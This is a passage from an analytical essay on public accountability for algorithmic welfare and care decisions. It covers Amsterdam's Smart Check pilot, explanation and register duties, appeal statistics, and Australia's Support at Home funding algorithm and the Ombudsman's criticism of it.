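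In 2023 the city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to get a wrongful flag, and Dutch citizens were more likely to get one than non-Dutch citizens. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased but were hardly any better at finding errors. It suspects the threshold for a flag was too low. The city could easily have fixed that, but a low threshold would not explain the reversed bias.

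The city gives a different account on openresearch.amsterdam, where it says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers judged the same applications as the model during the pilot. If they didn't, as Lighthouse Reports maintains, nobody could compare the two directly.

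It may be right to call the evidence of bias "inconclusive". Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. The rate for women is 22% higher, a gap of about 2 percentage points, but with so few people the estimate could be off by about 3 points in either direction. A city that needs to detect a gap of this size should work out beforehand how many cases it needs and what result would make it stop.

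Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. Members of the project team had wanted about another year. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Ending the pilot protected people from a new source of unfairness, but the city went back to its caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected.

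### One official and an end date

Groot Wassink could stop Smart Check because he was in charge of it and it was only a pilot. He later told the council that he would have found a biased system very difficult to justify. An official who expects to have to justify a system has a reason to read its test results closely. Brennan and colleagues likewise say that if an Australian law allows automation, it should identify the officers who are legally responsible for the decisions.

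A power with an end date lapses unless someone acts to renew it. The NDIS law instead provides for an independent review. Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) links this to a review due to start in October 2027, although the health department's summary gives 2029. The review must cover access, outcomes and appeal rights, but automation is not among its listed subjects, and the powers continue whatever it finds. The same law makes temporary rules lapse after 12 months, and Parliament could have done the same for the automation of judgement.

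An expiry date on the permission to use the algorithm works only if caseworkers can still decide cases without it, because people who depend on home support can't wait while parliament debates a renewal. The agency should keep enough caseworkers practised at this. Otherwise parliament will renew the permission every time because it has no alternative.

### Who should settle a disputed aim

Tests could not settle whether Amsterdam should profile welfare applicants at all, because that is a dispute about aims. There are several ways to resolve such disputes.

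| Method | Advantage | Weakness | Use in home support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters can remove its members | It often leaves the hard words undefined | What people are entitled to |
| Rulemaking | The agency must publish a draft and consider objections | Organised groups send most of the comments | The weight on awards that are too low |
| Citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot | Members have time to hear evidence | It is usually temporary and advisory | Whether an hour of company counts as help |
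| Standing council of affected people | Members know how the service works in practice | The agency can ignore it | The questionnaire, test results and later changes |

A citizens' assembly represents the public better than it represents a small group. If 2% of adults use home support, an assembly of 100 will include two of them on average, with a 13% chance of including none. An assembly could help decide how much the public should pay for, but it shouldn't replace a council of people who use the service.

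Amsterdam had such a council, the Participation Council, with up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021. In March 2022, before the first bias test, the council told the city to stop. It argued that running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. A project manager thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree.

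The city credits participation with a "crucial role", which is true of the choice of variables. But the project continued for 20 months after the Participation Council objected, and ended when the pilot gave an elected politician a result he couldn't defend. The objection may have made him more cautious, though nobody can say how much. The city abolished the council in 2024.

This pattern is common. *Cherry-picking Participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities and found that authorities were less likely to carry out those that were expensive, challenged existing policy or lacked support inside the municipality. Dropping Smart Check meant giving up years of work, a much greater loss than dropping a variable. Gaikwad and colleagues note that most attempts at public participation in AI only inform or consult people.

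Participation has more effect when somebody has to act on the result. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion reported to parliament, a parliamentary committee took up its recommendations, and voters changed the constitution in a 2018 referendum. Public opinion was already moving, so the procedure doesn't fully explain the change. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them, and the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10. Macron's promise gave them no way to make the government follow through.

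The home-support agency's council therefore needs the right to see test results and to get a written reply. It shouldn't have a veto, because its members don't represent the taxpayers or the people still waiting for help. But a formal objection should suspend the project until elected representatives vote on it. That rule would have brought Smart Check before Amsterdam's city council in March 2022, a year before the city councillors first heard of it.

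## Keeping a record from which the institution can be questioned

Suppose parliament authorises the home-support algorithm and, in March, a man who lives alone gets a letter awarding him nine hours a week. In September his sister asks why. By then his caseworker has signed another 250 decisions and the agency has updated the software. Unless somebody wrote down what happened in March, neither the agency nor a court or auditor can answer her.

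Different people need different parts of that record. The sister has no use for test results, and an auditor can't learn much from one man's letter. A model entry for his case might look like this:

| Who asks | What they need | Entry in the home-support record |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person | The reasons and the data used | Nine hours, from the answers he gave on 3 March: lives alone, needs help with bathing and meals |
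| Someone reviewing the case | Inputs, version, result and any override | All 40 answers; version 4.2; algorithm recommended 9 hours; caseworker awarded 9; no override; her note: "nobody to help him out of the bath" |
| An auditor | Objective, tests, changes and complaints | Match past hours within budget; errors in either direction count equally; no separate test on people who live alone; version 4.2 replaced 4.1 in January to cut spending by 2%; 312 complaints since |
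| The public | What the agency uses, where and under what authority | Recommends hours for every applicant in the country; the section of the law that allows it; the official who answers for it; the date the permission ends |

The most useful entry for a committee is probably the agency's admission that nobody tested the algorithm on people who live alone. The agency should have to fill in every field, even when the answer is embarrassing, because a blank is easy to overlook.

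A reviewer can check whether the case record is complete by running version 4.2 on the same 40 answers. If the result isn't nine hours, something is missing from the record. The agency therefore has to keep old versions of the software along with its records. Some of the harm takes two years to appear, so deleting either after 12 months is too soon. Privacy is a good reason to remove names from old records, but not to destroy everything else.

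Even a complete record can't establish that nine hours is too few, because it contains only what the agency knew. So the caseworker's note matters, because it is the only line in the file that didn't come from the form.

### What an explanation has to contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check suggested she might not pay. She asked the firm behind the check, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had assessed her. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means.

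The firm has to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The home-support agency could produce that kind of explanation automatically. The software would change one of the man's answers, recalculate his award, record the difference, and repeat this for each of the other 39 answers. For every applicant, this would take a few million calculations a year in total, which is very little for a computer. His letter might then tell him that he would have got eleven hours if he lived with somebody else. He could see from this that something was wrong, whereas the committee had to compare two groups to discover the gap.

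An agency could avoid this by choosing harmless examples, such as telling him that he would get more hours if he couldn't feed himself. The rule should therefore require the letter to list every answer that would by itself have changed the award by an hour or more. Even then, the letter only explains how the algorithm reached nine hours, without justifying the number.

The European right covers decisions that a computer makes alone, but a caseworker's signature may not be enough to take an agency's decision outside the rule. In 2023 the same court held that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

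### Lazar's duty of explanation

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who govern by algorithm owe an explanation to the whole political community, including people whom a given decision doesn't affect. An agency that uses software to decide how much help people get has power over them, and Lazar argues that good results aren't enough to justify power. The right body must hold it and follow proper procedures. In his view, both conditions depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether they are met. They can do so only if the agency can explain its decisions, including the software behind them.

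If he is right, the home-support agency would owe an explanation even if all 100,000 awards were correct. It also couldn't excuse itself by saying that its model is too complicated for anyone to understand, because it chose the model.

People might prefer good decisions that nobody can explain to bad decisions that everybody understands. This is a serious objection in medicine, where a trial can establish that an opaque tool saves lives. It is much weaker in home support, where the agency has no benchmark and so can't prove that its decisions are good. Lazar's condition is also demanding if it means that every citizen must be able to follow the explanation. A more practical reading is that enough people outside the agency, such as journalists and disability charities, can follow it and are free to tell everyone else.

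### What governments publish

In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and access to government information, examined 23 federal agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. To see whether an ordinary person could find out if an agency automated any decisions, its staff searched the agencies' websites, publication plans and AI statements rather than asking the agencies. The OAIC published the results in January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

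Of the 23 agencies, only four disclosed that they used automation in decisions, and none of the four was clear about how. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. None had published a policy on automation. According to the report's text, two agencies probably used automation without disclosing it, but its list of results has three.

Some of the agencies that disclosed nothing may not use automation, even though they are authorised to. The public can't tell which ones, so OAIC recommended that every authorised agency publish whether it uses automation.

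It also wanted agencies to include simple calculators as well as AI. One regulator said in its AI statement that it didn't use AI in decisions without human oversight, while its online portal was calculating fees automatically. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, relied on averaging people's incomes, so a register limited to AI could have left it out.

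Canada has had a federal AI register since November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, which come from 42 of the government's more than 200 bodies. It counts what the entries contain, then codes their descriptions for what they reveal about data, staff discretion, training and uncertainty.

About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and almost a quarter of the entries didn't specify the data. Many descriptions included expected efficiency gains but not possible errors, and few covered how staff learned to use a system or when they could disagree with it. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search uses 28 banks of personal data to help flag high-risk travellers, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the flags.

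Das and colleagues conclude that the register obscures human discretion. They studied descriptions, so they can't establish how officers behave, and their coding involved a good deal of interpretation. Many of the gaps may also be unintentional. None of the fields they list covers training, overrides or known errors, and officials filling in a form seldom volunteer information it has no field for. If so, adding fields for these topics would help.

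A better form wouldn't help when whole systems are left out of the register. Canadian immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files, but no entry in the register has that name. The immigration department says Chinook is a spreadsheet tool and not AI. A register should therefore cover any software that substantially shapes a decision about a person, whether or not its maker calls it AI.

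The British and Dutch governments began earlier. Since 2024, Britain has required central departments to complete a common form for significant algorithmic tools, though as government policy and not by statute. A parliamentary committee found only 33 published records by January 2025. The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 and had several hundred entries by early 2025, many from municipalities, although no general law obliged public bodies to add their systems. These counts are hard to interpret without an estimate of how many systems each government uses.

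### Good documents and puzzled applicants

Canada's visitor-visa system is much better documented than most. It sorts applications from abroad by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, while officers make every refusal. The immigration department published an impact assessment and an outside review by the National Research Council, which praised the model's transparency. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. The department kept it partly because more complex models would have been harder to explain.

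In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums, used software to group them by topic, and closely read the three groups about visitor visas, which made up roughly 5% of the posts.

The applicants were mostly guessing. One post described a friend who was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had reported having C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover. Others wondered whether an American visa or a different passport would help. The official assessment rated the system's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", but applicants described delays that affected job offers and whether their parents could attend a birth.

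People who post on Reddit aren't typical applicants, as Das and colleagues acknowledge. Officers make the refusals, so puzzlement about a refusal is not evidence against the algorithm. But it does suggest that the department answered a question few applicants were asking. The man with C$1,500 needed to be told how much money would have been enough, not shown a decision tree.

The department also keeps audit trails and logs of overrides, but many of these aren't public. Withholding individual files is reasonable, but publishing the yearly number of overrides wouldn't endanger anyone's privacy, and it would let outsiders ask why the number was so low or high.

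### Australia's new duty

From 10 December 2026, Australian government agencies and most organisations with a turnover above A$3 million must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) sets out three conditions for this duty: a computer program makes a decision on the organisation's behalf, or does something "substantially and directly related" to it; the decision could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly; and the program uses that person's personal information.

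The home-support agency would meet all three, even though a caseworker signs every letter. A program can qualify if it is a key factor in a human decision, according to the law firm Holding Redlich's summary of the regulator's guidance, *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026). An effect that would be trivial for most people may count as significant for a disabled person, as Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) explains.

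The policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help with. The agency could comply by writing that it uses information about applicants' health and households to help decide their hours of support. The public would then know that the algorithm exists, which is more than most of the 23 agencies disclosed, but the man would learn nothing about his nine hours.

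OAIC says the duty doesn't require anyone to notify the person affected and creates no right to request information or contest a decision. Western Australia's law goes further. Since July 2026, organisations it covers must notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use automation, and let people ask for a human to intervene.

### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

If the agency tells applicants which answers earn more hours, some will exaggerate. The agency can reasonably keep a few things from the public, such as the signs that trigger a fraud check, as long as auditors and courts can see them. But the risk of exaggeration is a poor reason to hide the main criteria, because an assessor can check what applicants say, for example by visiting a man who claims he can't get out of the bath. Secrecy also doesn't stop people from trying to work out the rules. Das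 and colleagues suggest that when visa applicants have to guess the criteria, some may shape or misrepresent their applications to fit the guess, though they didn't measure how often this happens. People with unusual circumstances get less help from online forums, so secrecy probably hurts them most.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU court ruled that a firm claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. In Australia, organisations can leave commercially confidential information out of their privacy policies, but only if disclosure could harm their commercial interests and not merely attract criticism, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). In most cases, explanation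 and secrecy conflict less than companies suggest, because an applicant who wants to know which answers mattered doesn't need the source code.

The staff time needed depends on whether caseworkers or software write the record. A half-hour justification of every decision would take up about 31 caseworkers. If the software automatically saves the answers, version and result, and the caseworker spends two minutes adding a note, the notes take about 3,300 hours a year, the work of about two caseworkers. If the public entry and the auditor's file take another 300 hours, that adds 11 seconds per decision. OAIC expects publication to save money by reducing formal requests for information, though it gives no figures.

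### What experts can't explain to outsiders

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a more troubling objection to transparency in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022). Experts often act on reasons that only people with similar training can appreciate. If they have to justify themselves to outsiders, they may invent reasons that outsiders will accept. Or they may do only what they can justify to outsiders, which makes their work worse.

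Suppose an experienced assessor visits the man and notices that he keeps his coat on indoors and that his kettle is dusty. She thinks he is coping much less well than he claims, and wants to give him eleven hours. None of the five reasons on the override screen fits. She can tick "reduced mobility", which is false, or leave him with nine hours, and in either case the record will show no sign of a problem.

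Nguyen doesn't conclude that institutions should abandon transparency, because it exposes corruption and bias, but he thinks it conflicts with experts' use of their judgement. The agency can reduce the conflict by replacing the five reasons with a blank box for the assessor and having other experienced assessors read what she writes. The public can see how many overrides there were and which groups gained or lost by them. Comparing the groups is still necessary because a prejudiced assessor could fill the box with equally plausible observations.

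His argument protects the algorithm's designers much less. They chose past hours as the proxy and decided to treat an award that is too low as no worse than one that is too high. Neither choice depends on a trained eye for details like dusty kettles, and the designers can explain both to anyone.

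## Giving affected people the power to contest decisions

The man who lives alone can now read in his letter that he would have got eleven hours a week if he shared his home, but he still gets nine. To get more, he needs someone with the power to change the award to look at his case again.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people should be able to contest decisions even when an institution treats them well, because someone is free only if nobody else can interfere in their life at will. A slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master can stop being kind. The home-support agency has some of this power over anyone who can't get out of the bath alone. Elections do little to limit that power, since few voters use home support.

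Pettit therefore wants democracy to be *contestatory* as well as electoral. *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000) compares voters to policy's authors and people who challenge decisions to its editors. To challenge a decision, people need reasons they can attack, a way to object, and a forum that hears the objection properly. They do not get a veto, so the man may have to accept nine hours if an impartial reviewer gives his interests the same weight as everyone else's.

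One objection is that this gives power to unelected reviewers. The objection is weak when a reviewer decides whether nine hours are "enough" for one man, because parliament wrote that word and somebody has to apply it. It is stronger when a reviewer rejects a rule that divides the whole budget, since giving him more hours may leave fewer for someone who isn't part of the case. A sensible compromise would let reviewers change individual awards themselves but require them to send a bad rule back to the minister, with a deadline for a reply.

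### What a challenge needs

The designer has eight choices to make, and a bad one can make the others useless.

| Choice | A workable rule for home support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The letter mentions the software and explains how to object | People may otherwise assume the amount is fixed |
| Reasons | The letter lists the answers that changed the award | The man can spot a wrong answer |
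| Who may object | The applicant, a relative, an advocate, or a charity for a group | Many applicants are too ill to do it alone |
| Time limit | Six months, or longer if the harm appeared later | A fall may come long after the letter |
| Effect in the meantime | Existing hours continue until the review ends | Nobody can give back a missed bath |
| Who reviews | An assessor from another team, who visits the home | The file may omit what matters |
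| Power to substitute | The reviewer can set a new amount | The agency can't simply repeat its decision |
| Similar cases | The agency looks for others with the same fault | Most of them will never object |

A reviewer's power to substitute its own decision matters most when the agency used an algorithm. If the reviewer can only ask the agency to reconsider, the agency can run the same version of the algorithm on the same 40 answers and get nine hours again.

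Continuing someone's hours during a review costs money, but the agency already owes that money to people who win. Suppose 1,000 people contest a cut of two hours a week, an hour costs £20, and reviews take eight weeks. The agency spends £320,000, but if 43% of them win, it already owed about £138,000 of that. The rule helps only people who already have an award. New applicants have no earlier hours to keep, so they need a fast route for urgent cases.

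### How much process is worth its cost

Money spent on reviews could otherwise pay for services such as baths. American courts weigh such costs using a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health, officials obtained medical reports, and his payments stopped. He could have a hearing only after that, and people typically waited more than a year for a decision.

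The Court considered three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what the safeguard would cost the government. It decided that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his payments stopped, because disability benefits did not depend on being poor and doctors' reports usually settled the medical question. Justice Brennan, who dissented, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

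The same test could give a different answer for home support, where the decision depends on how someone lives as well as on their medical condition. Suppose 8,000 of 100,000 applicants are awarded too little care, typically by two hours a week, worth £2,080 a year. A second caseworker could phone applicants at £50 a call, which would correct a quarter of the errors among those called. Calling everyone would cost £5 million and correct 2,000 awards, worth about £4.2 million a year. If 5,000 of the errors affect the 20,000 applicants who live alone, calling only them would cost £1 million and correct 1,250 awards, worth £2.6 million a year. These figures leave out the cost of the extra care because the agency already owes it.

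The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the Court's calculation leaves out dignity, since people may want a hearing even when it wouldn't change the result. The calculation also requires an error rate, which the home-support agency doesn't have because it has no benchmark. The Court faced the same problem. Hearings had reversed 58.6% of one group of contested decisions but only 3.3% of decisions overall, and the Court warned against relying on bare statistics.

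### Why appeals cannot measure error

In the example agency, people with wrongly low awards are ten times as likely to appeal as everyone else, and much more likely to win:

| | Wrongly low awards | Other awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 400 (5%) | 460 (0.5%) | 860 |
| Successful appeals | 320 (80%) | 46 (10%) | 366 |

The appeals succeed 43% of the time, but 7,680 of the 8,000 errors, or 96%, remain. The true share of wrongly low awards is 8%, so the director would be misusing the figures if she told parliament that reviewers changed fewer than 0.4% of her agency's decisions. A critic who replied that 43% of decisions are wrong would be misusing them too.

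A much better agency could report the same numbers. Suppose it set only 2,000 awards too low, and 20% of the people who received them appealed, as did about 0.47% of everyone else. With the same chances of success, it would also have 860 appeals and 366 successes. Appeals data alone cannot distinguish the two agencies, because the data do not include people who had a good case but did not appeal.

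Improving access to appeals can make an agency look worse. If advocates persuaded 20% of the 8,000 to appeal, the success rate would rise to 64%, even though the agency would be correcting four times as many errors. Making the appeal form harder to find could halve the number of appeals in both groups without changing the success rate.

KFF found that patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023, and that the plans at least partly reversed more than 80% of the refusals they reconsidered. That is a good reason to examine the refusals that patients didn't appeal, though the share of those that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

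### Australia's aged-care assessment

In November 2025 Australia introduced Support at Home, a programme that funds care for older people in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and fills in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then selects a funding level, and another determines how urgently the person needs a place.

The eight funding levels range from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. A mistake of one level can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

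The funding algorithm follows a points system in the Aged Care Rules 2025. According to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), it first gives heavy weight to whether someone can carry out physical tasks. A woman with dementia who can physically wash herself may therefore count as independent and move towards a lower level before the algorithm factors in her memory, even if she is unsafe in the shower without supervision.

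The designers had no benchmark for these points. They could have assessed many people, recorded what care each person needed, and checked whether that care led to good results. Hindustan Times reports that there is no public evidence that anyone did this, and that experts instead estimated how much support each set of answers called for. The questionnaire also combines 11 established tests, each with its own errors.

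Assessors originally expected to be able to correct the result. HelloCare (2025) describes official guidance from May 2025 that let them adjust it, and the software had override buttons. The government then removed this power. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement for the purpose of subsection 583(6) of the Aged Care Act* (2025) confirms that funding levels for ongoing home support are automated. Assessors still use their judgement when entering answers, but they can't change the funding level the software produces.

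The government's reason is consistency. If funding is limited, two people with the same needs should get the same amount, whichever assessor visits them. The argument is serious because assessors differ, and a confident family may persuade one to be generous. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) also accepts that well-designed systems can make decisions more consistent. But the algorithm treats people with the same needs alike only if they give the same answers, and it can consistently give too little to everyone whose main difficulty the questions miss.

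A ban on overrides may not even produce consistent results. An assessor who thinks the result is unsafe can go back and describe the woman as less able to wash herself than she is. This would help her, but it would also put a false answer in her file, and anyone who later used the files to improve the algorithm would draw the wrong conclusions. The sources give no evidence of how often this happens.

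By April 2026 about 800 people had asked for a review. If assessments continued at the previous year's rate of at least 200,000, that is roughly 1% of assessments or less, close to the share who appeal in the home-support example. We can infer equally little from it about how many awards are wrong. People often didn't know how the algorithm had reached their level, so they found it hard to say what was wrong with the result.

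A review that only checks whether the software followed the rules could correct a mistyped answer, but it couldn't help the woman with dementia, whose answers may be accurate.

### The Ombudsman's report

After an investigation that began in April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that public information did not explain how answers led to results. The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations from the Robodebt royal commission. Together, these would have given people plain explanations, a route to review and access to the rules behind a decision, and would have set up a body to check how agencies automate.

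The department defended its testing by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also criticised the department's supervision of assessment organisations. The department had not checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

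Orange City Life reports Anderson's view that the department had failed, and perhaps still failed, to understand "key components of the legal framework it created". That is a particularly damaging finding for a forum to make, because an institution can't properly explain a decision if it doesn't understand what it had the power to decide.

His ten recommendations include changing the law so that assessors can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. He also called for a review of the legislation and the algorithm's rules, clearer information about how to have a decision reviewed, and stronger audits. SocialMag reports that he also criticised the department for using complaints too little to detect faults. One complaint came from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

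Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. His report is strong evidence that the department can't justify its confidence in the tool, but it doesn't show that most people get too little. An algorithm with no override could still be more accurate than the assessors. The government has announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027. It may help settle this if the reviewers examine what happens to people as well as the rules.

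The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the Ombudsman's report. Anderson welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. How much publication helps someone with a wrong award depends on whether an advocate can use the information to run the rules and find the answer that lowered the award.

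### The planned review route

The Senate and the government disagree about who should be able to correct a result. On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to return decisions about support levels to assessors. On the same day, the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, announced a narrower route, in which assessment organisations could refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had missed someone's needs. This route is expected to open in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances.

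The Inspector-General of Aged Care thought this fell well short of an override, and the Ombudsman doubted it would be enough. A referral can protect people with rare conditions, but an "exceptional" route seems badly suited to an error that might be common. The woman with dementia has a common condition, and if the rules undervalue her needs, they also undervalue the needs of thousands of others.

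In November a Senate committee also called for a human override of the algorithm at the point of assessment, one of 19 recommendations in its interim report, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The committee extended its inquiry until November 2027, and its Labor members reserved their position. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June, so a more generous algorithm would not by itself get them care sooner. It could make others wait longer unless the budget and the supply of care workers grew.

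### Do people correct algorithms?

An override is useful only if the person using it can recognise a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on human oversight and concluded from earlier experiments that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They often can't judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and their corrections can introduce new bias. The promise of a human check may also make officials more willing to adopt a bad system, and a caseworker may then take the blame for its mistakes.

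Later research gives him some support. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. However, each professional saw only a limited number of artificial cases, and a pattern of discrimination is hard to notice one applicant at a time.

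American evidence on whether judges make better bail decisions than algorithms is mixed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. But in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a Wisconsin trial that randomised whether a judge saw a risk score. The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would generally have made them worse.

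The most encouraging case for home support comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with what the caller said and with the family's records.

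An override is therefore most likely to help when the person has information the algorithm doesn't have. An assessor who has seen a man's dusty kettle is more likely to be right than a clerk who has only his 40 answers. But she still has to choose her cases well, because if she raised awards at random in the example agency, she would be right only 8% of the time. If an award that is too high is as bad as one that is too low, she needs to be right more than half the time to do more good than harm. That threshold falls to a quarter if the minister decides that too little help is three times as bad as too much.

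The power also has to be built into the software. Australia changed its welfare law in 2022 to require officials to consider whether to cancel a jobseeker's payment, but nobody added that step to the computer system. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the system kept cancelling payments automatically, without officials considering the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* warns that a "human in the loop" can be deceptive when the software effectively determines the result.

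The home-support agency should give its assessors real authority to override awards and enough time to use it, and should not penalise them for using it often. To keep decisions consistent, it can also compare overrides between assessors. If one assessor raises 30% of awards and her colleagues raise 4%, somebody should visit a few of her clients before deciding whether she is too generous or the others are too cautious.

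### Rights in the EU and Britain

European law gives some people a right to contest automated decisions, but the man with nine hours might not have it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, when a computer alone makes a significant decision about someone on the basis of their consent or a contract, that person can generally demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. When national law authorises the decision, as it usually does for a public agency, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but legislators have more freedom to choose them.

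The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of these rules in February 2026. Organisations can now automate more kinds of decisions, although tighter limits remain for those that use health data and other sensitive information. They must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights apply only when no human was meaningfully involved, so they don't cover a case that a caseworker has properly considered, even if she agrees with the algorithm.

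The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the home-support case because it also applies to systems that only assist a human. Systems that help public bodies decide who gets essential benefits count as high-risk under the Act, which requires human oversight of them and entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them. The main duties for such systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU's omnibus law, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before then.

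An explanation also doesn't give a person the power to change the award. The AI Act probably wouldn't cover a system like Australia's if that system only applies rules that people wrote, as the Australian department maintains. For most people who want more hours, an ordinary right of appeal is more useful than either law. British benefit claimants, for example, can ask for a reconsideration and then appeal to a tribunal, which can replace the decision whether a computer or a person made it.

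### Reaching people who do not appeal

A right to contest decisions helps people who can fill in forms, find evidence and tolerate a dispute with the agency they depend on. Those with the greatest needs may be the least able to do this. Australia's Inspector-General of Aged Care objects that the country's reliance on complaints places an undue burden on older people, especially those who have experienced trauma or lack support.

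Research on disability benefits suggests that procedural burdens matter. Deshpande and Li, in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), studied the closure of American social security offices where people could get help with their claims. The number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, and by more among people with little education. An appeal usually demands more than an application, so such burdens could well have a greater effect on appeals.

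Advocates can help people contest decisions. Requests to Australia's Older Persons Advocacy Network for information and help rose by 50% over three months under the new system. But even if advocates quadrupled the number of appeals from the 8,000, 84% of the errors would remain.

Group complaints can achieve more than individual ones because they let someone examine the rule itself. In 2016 Arkansas introduced an algorithm that set home-care hours for disabled people. Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) describes how Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The assessor couldn't explain why. Legal Aid lawyers sued on behalf of several people, and the case revealed that the software miscalculated hours for people with cerebral palsy, an error that one woman asking for her own hours back would have had little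 chance of discovering.

The agency can also start a review without waiting for anyone to ask. Sensible triggers include a large cut, a hospital admission soon after the decision, or an assessor's note that the award looks unsafe. The £50 calls to people who live alone would also prompt reviews. Automatic reviews still miss errors that nobody thought to look for, so the agency also needs to review a random sample of cases.

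Appeals are a good way to discover what kinds of error exist, but not how many, so each successful appeal should lead to a search for similar cases. Suppose reviewers trace 100 of the 320 justified successes to the same fault, such as the algorithm ignoring that someone has nobody to help them out of the bath. The agency corrects the rule, reruns the algorithm on its stored records, and finds another 2,500 people with wrongly low awards. Corrected errors rise from 320 to 2,820, or from 4% to 35% of the total.

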